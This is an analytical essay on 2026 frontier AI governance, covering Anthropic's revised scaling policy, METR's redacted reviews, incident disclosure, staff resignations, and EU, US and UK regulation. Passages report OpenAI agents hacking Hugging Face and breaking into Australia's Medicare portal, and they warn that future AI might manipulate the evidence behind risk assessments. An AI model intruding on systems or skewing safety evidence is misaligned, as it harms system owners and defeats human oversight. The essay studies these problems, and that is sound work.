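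Anthropic's old promise was less firm than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. The next version let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same, or if it has a clear lead.

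### The case for and against the change

Anthropic gave several reasons for rewriting the policy. It had expected its thresholds to be clear, but its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests can no longer rule out danger, though passing them does not prove a model is dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation and that some of the strictest safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

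The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he took significant responsibility for it and that some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that "officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later".

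Williams and Freund still saw serious drawbacks. A company that paused would be giving up money to show that it thought the danger was real, which might move governments to act. A report admitting that risks are too high would have less effect if the company carried on anyway. Other companies might also weaken their promises without adding the public risk reports and safety goals that Anthropic introduced to compensate. And if Anthropic believes that only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation.

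The defence is convincing about honesty, but it is also an admission that the old promise was not robust to competition. Anthropic also claims that pausing alone could make the world less safe, which depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals. Every company can believe that about itself, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic seems to accept this implication, because it wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

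OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence against that view. On August 7 it said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after tests found significant progress in cybersecurity and in coding by AI agents, which act with little supervision (X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026)). On August 18 it said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems. So a company can hold back while competing with others, even when no law requires it. But the pause was partial, and the August 18 announcement came a month after one of OpenAI's agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing, so OpenAI may have been protecting its reputation as well as the public.

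Many experts consider competition itself a major danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over the next five years. Racing between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if nobody took further precautions, and a chance below 10% with practical precautions. These figures are opinions rather than measured frequencies.

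### Outside reviewers and control of the evidence

Outside reviewers can make a promise more credible if they see the evidence and can publish what they find. Anthropic's main reviewer has been METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI speeding up AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions.

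METR's freedom to publish varied during 2026. For a September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked without pay, relied mainly on information from Anthropic and tested the model over ten working days. METR drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR signed off on it. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still make reviewers cautious, even if the company never uses it.

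Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access from August 12 to October 29, providing test scores for unreleased models, internal data on training and interviews with researchers. This let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

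The public wording was consistent with the central estimate, but it understated how close the company might be to an important threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, a model crosses a danger threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. Anthropic must then get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report on that model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed by the time of METR's report (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected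 from future models.

Honest people could disagree about the number. Most of the METR team thought that by October, Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic had thought its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since publishing one team's progress can make a race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and outsiders can't tell how much each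 motive contributed.

METR is not fully independent either. AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it access to models and let it use them for free, and they could stop doing so. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, by Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), recommends using evaluators who do not depend on a developer's cooperation or money and can publish their own findings.

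In the autumn of 2026 both companies offered outsiders more access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These four groups can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Inspectors of American nuclear plants also kept much of what they learned private, but they had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant. Assessors whose access depends on a voluntary agreement can criticise a company but cannot order it to stop.

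### A breach reported three months late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Hugging Face hack in July also surprised officials, X-Risk Daily reports.

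Late disclosure does harm even when a breach turns out to be minor, because the owner of a system can't check what the intruder saw or fix the weakness that let it in until they know about the break-in. How much blame OpenAI deserves depends on when it discovered the breach. If it found out in June, it withheld a warning for months. If it didn't find out until September, its monitoring had missed an agent breaking into a government system, which is perhaps a more worrying failure.

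OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, according to *Fortune*. A voluntary system gives companies little reason to be this open, because a company that publishes 19 incidents looks worse than a rival that publishes none. Anthropic faces the same problem with its risk reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the August report for revealing alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. A less sympathetic reader could use the same facts to argue that Anthropic is more dangerous than competitors that disclose less.

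### Leaving or staying

If companies cannot restrain themselves, their employees might refuse to take part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026). On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged staff who care about safety to quit, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

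There is a good case for leaving an AI company. Companies need skilled people, so enough departures would slow them down. A resignation is also a believable warning, because the person gives up a salary and influence. Employees who stay may have less power than they hope. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at a contractor argued against launching in freezing weather, and managers overruled them.

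The main worry about resignations is that they leave less careful people in charge. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would object to releasing a risky model, and managers delay a release if at least 25 object. If ten of the 30 resign and the company replaces them with people who would not object, only 20 objectors remain and the release goes ahead. The resignations slow the company only until the replacements have learned the job.

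Anthropic's safeguards depend partly on careful staff. At least 200 employees must receive each risk report unredacted, so they can object if the public version is misleading. Staff can also report breaches of the policy anonymously, but both rules do little if the people most likely to object have left.

Leaving is also a collective action problem. One researcher who resigns makes a personal sacrifice but hardly slows the company, while several hundred resigning together might force it to change its plans. A pledge to leave once enough colleagues had signed would make going first less risky, but rival companies could still hire new people to do the same work.

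Whether an employee should leave depends largely on what they can stop. Staying probably does more good if they can block a release, and leaving gives up little if managers routinely override their objections. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, but he considers current models low-risk and was still at the company when Coxon left.

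### Telling selfishness from carelessness and honest disagreement

The clearest case of carelessness is one that Anthropic itself disclosed. According to a cybersecurity blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had no obvious reason to want the gap, and disclosing it was embarrassing.

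Carelessness in large organisations often builds up slowly. Barkett and colleagues apply the idea of "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a dangerous practice because nothing has gone wrong. Before the *Challenger* disaster, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe flight made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe. The people who approved the launch believed it was safe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face similar pressures, since each release without a disaster makes it harder to argue for caution about the next. They chose their historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases illustrate how this process happens but not how often it ends in disaster.

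Selfishness is harder to establish than carelessness. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause served its commercial interests, but a company that sincerely believed its own argument would have done the same. One possible test is whether a company's mistakes tend to benefit it. If careless errors were equally likely to help or hurt the company, the chance of ten in a row helping it would be about one in a thousand. But the pressure to release products can also bias sincere people's errors in the company's favor, so even a long run of such errors would not prove bad faith.

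Readers also can't tell from published documents what a company left out, or whether it would have delayed a profitable model if its tests had gone badly. The evidence may become harder to trust as AI systems produce more of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August already includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of whether its models might act against human wishes. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that future systems might do much of the research behind its risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence.

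## Binding rules and government oversight of AI

The European Union and California have laws in force for developers of the most capable AI models, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. These laws turn parts of the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties, but none of them requires a licence to release a model.

| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
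| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

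The EU duties in the table apply to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. Developers of less powerful general-purpose models mainly have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could impose fines only from August 2, 2026. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

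A separate part of the Act sets duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants. Those duties were to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place.

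SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. It requires each company to keep its own promises, but lets the company rewrite them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its promise to pause. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. The law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

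California's $1 million fine is what a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in every ten minutes or so, so it matters mostly for the publicity and the lawsuit that come with it. The EU could fine the same company $1.5 billion.

Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Companies write these frameworks themselves, so they can word the requirements ambiguously.

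Incident reporting rules also have gaps. California's SB 53 mostly defines a critical incident as one involving death, injury or a sharply higher risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI probably did not have to report its agent's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. Any report would have gone to California rather than Australia. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, has called for compulsory reporting and a power to investigate serious incidents.

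Narrower rules are easier to enforce. In October 2026 New York banned twelve kinds of unsafe chatbot feature for minors and for users whose age the operator has not checked, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. An inspector can test for a forbidden feature by using the product, but needs access to a company's staff, data and unreleased models to check whether it has adequately assessed a catastrophic risk.

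### The American framework and the June shutdown

The United States has no comparable federal law. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and on June 2 President Trump signed an executive order in response. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing.

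The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified several possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the dangers.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone (*Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, 2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Addington, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models*,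 2026).

On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and that it did not think the process "should become the long-term default" (RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)). The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

Officials completed the framework by August but did not publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework lets companies submit closed models for review and explicitly avoids restricting open models after release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the document and then sued for it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). More than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right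 coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, mainly citing national security, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of internal advice. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model.

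### Institution or official discretion?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to de facto licensing. No single step does so, he argues, but a company that has seen a rival's models disappear will treat a government request as an order. His later analysis for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October, lists things the public still does not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

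This complaint also comes from outside the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as creating an involuntary licensing system. The America First Policy Institute defends the framework, arguing that it standardises a practice companies had already begun and lets the government learn of dangerous capabilities early.

The June intervention's one real strength was speed. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, whereas a new law would have taken months at least. But an institution needs lasting rules and a way to apply them, and outsiders cannot tell whether such rules exist. The large companies have read the framework, but open-source developers mostly have not (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Developers who have not seen the framework, including careless ones, cannot follow any rules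 it contains.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether the government acted out of caution or retaliation. The administration had been disputing military uses of Claude with Anthropic for months, and a critic quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were punishing the company. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence against this, because OpenAI had no such dispute, although OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

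The system's legal basis is also weak. An article in Just Security argues that compulsory licensing would need authority from an existing or new statute, and the June order cites none. A later president could drop the framework as easily as this one created it. On this evidence, the framework is closer to official discretion than to a robust institution, since it works well only if the officials running it are careful and fair.

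Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the hacking test could help a developer train a model to pass it. But that does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the deadlines or the appeal process. Conner proposes that Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

### The Manchester Compact and a ban on superintelligence

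National rules cannot bind developers elsewhere. On November 30, 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). It has four aims:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
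- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors

Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to agree the compact in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. The government's AI Security Institute will propose standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. The day before the announcement, the institute's directors warned Burnham in a letter that there was no reliable evidence that current methods could make more capable systems safe (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

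The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States, China and the EU, which are home to almost all leading developers. But it works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement, and it cannot penalise a member that breaks one. The compact does not yet include anything like the trade restrictions that helped make the ozone treaty work. Britain has no dedicated AI law and is putting international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

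Even an unenforceable text could be useful later. Chatham House, a London think tank, expects that binding global action to keep autonomous systems from escalating a crisis is "decades away at best". It recommends drafting agreements now so that governments can adopt them quickly after a disaster. It cites as precedent a 2016 amendment to the ozone treaty. The United States and others had drafted the amendment years before there was enough political support to pass it.

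Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law.

A ban has the advantage that nobody has to decide how much safety is enough. Like Parfit's bluntest solution, it would stop selfish, careless and mistaken developers, if inspectors could enforce it. If the British institute is right about current safety methods, it is reasonable to wait until somebody can show that superintelligence is safe.

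The main objections concern the ban's definition and reach. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but that is also hard to define. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, so officials would have to decide when assistance becomes self-improvement. An American ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue, and the new department could make the same kinds of mistake as the officials who handled Fable 5.

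Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether American law treats model weights as speech, and that any licensing system should include free speech protections either way.

### How far the comparison with vaccination holds

Vaccine mandates have produced some of the best evidence on compelling people to cooperate, but AI differs from measles in several ways.

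Only a handful of companies can build the most capable AI models, which makes oversight more practical than it is for school vaccination, where about 3.7 million children start kindergarten in the United States each year. A government could station inspectors at every one of these companies, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. But the inspectors' work would be much harder than checking a vaccination record, which takes a school a minute, because AI companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and how they fail. Having so few companies also makes regulatory capture easier.

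One careless developer may do far more harm than one unvaccinated child. In a community where 95% of people are immune to measles and R0 is 15, each case leads to 0.75 new ones on average, so an outbreak dies out after about four cases. The harm from an AI disaster might not be limited in this way. Suppose that ten developers each run an independent 2% risk a year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then 18%. If all ten adopt precautions that cut their own risk to 0.2%, the total falls to 2%, but if one refuses, the total is nearly 4%. This strengthens the case for binding rules only if they reach every developer, and no national law does.

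No one knows what share of AI developers must comply, or how strictly, to prevent a disaster. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much was needed to avert a catastrophe. In an invented example, ten countries can each pay 1 to help prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 5. If everyone knows that eight payments are enough and seven countries have paid, the eighth gains 4 by paying. But if the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten, each payment reduces the chance of disaster by only a tenth. That is worth 0.5 to the country that pays, so a selfish country keeps its money. Uncertainty therefore makes voluntary cooperation less likely and strengthens the case for compulsion. An AI regulator also cannot tell when it has compelled enough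 compliance, whereas a health department can aim for 95% vaccination coverage.

AI rules become outdated much faster than vaccine requirements. A measles requirement can stay the same for decades, but a limit based on the number of calculations used in training becomes less useful whenever developers find a way to build an equally capable model with fewer. *AI Governance* (2024), an article by public health and law researchers, recommends starting with voluntary standards, which are quicker to revise, and giving them legal force where possible. American regulators already do this for hospitals by relying on a private body's accreditation standards. Fast change is therefore a reason to keep technical details out of statutes, but not a reason to do without institutions. An agency needs some discretion to update its own tests, and the Fable 5 case suggests that it should have to publish its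 reasons.

A late vaccine mandate still helps, because a child who missed a measles dose can have it next month. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, which weakens any rule that takes effect after release. The case for checks before release is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones, which a company can switch off. But a check in one country does little if people there can download an equally dangerous model published in another. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain. Openness also has a political advantage, because officials cannot take an open model away from everyone overnight, as they did with Fable 5.

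The weakest part of the comparison is the evidence. Researchers have measured how well the measles vaccine works and how often it causes harm, so a parent who thinks it more dangerous than measles is mistaken. Experts disagree widely about the risks of advanced AI, and nobody has measured how much SB 53 or the EU's duties reduce them, so a developer who objects to a safety rule may be right. This uncertainty weakens the case for forcing every company to use one particular safeguard but strengthens the case for compulsory testing and incident reports, which would produce some of the missing evidence and do less damage if the fears prove exaggerated.

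### Resilience and liability instead of central control

Critics see this uncertainty as a reason to avoid central control. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that standards should emerge from experience, and that licensing would protect established companies from new competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a government able to block a model's release could demand political concessions for allowing it, including control over the model's output.

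The alternative usually combines resilience with liability. Resilience means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, for example by repairing software before attackers can exploit it. It has a large advantage over controls on developers, because a hospital with secure computers is safer whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. Trump's June order created a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and repairing software flaws. A British bill would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

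Resilience still needs institutions. Mengesha argues that companies will provide too little of it because it is a public good. He proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies and government agencies state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. Some disasters may also be too large or too fast for any preparation to contain.

Liability means that a company pays for the harm it causes. This gives the company a reason to look for the safest design, so officials don't have to know what it is. Liability suits cases with an identifiable victim, such as a lawsuit by parents who allege that Google's Gemini helped their 13-year-old daughter plan her suicide. A court can examine what the chatbot wrote and decide whether Google was at fault.

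Liability works badly for the largest risks because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion, but the company expects to lose only $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. A small developer that publishes dangerous model weights has even less to lose. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, as it does for nuclear operators, but it would also require a binding rule.
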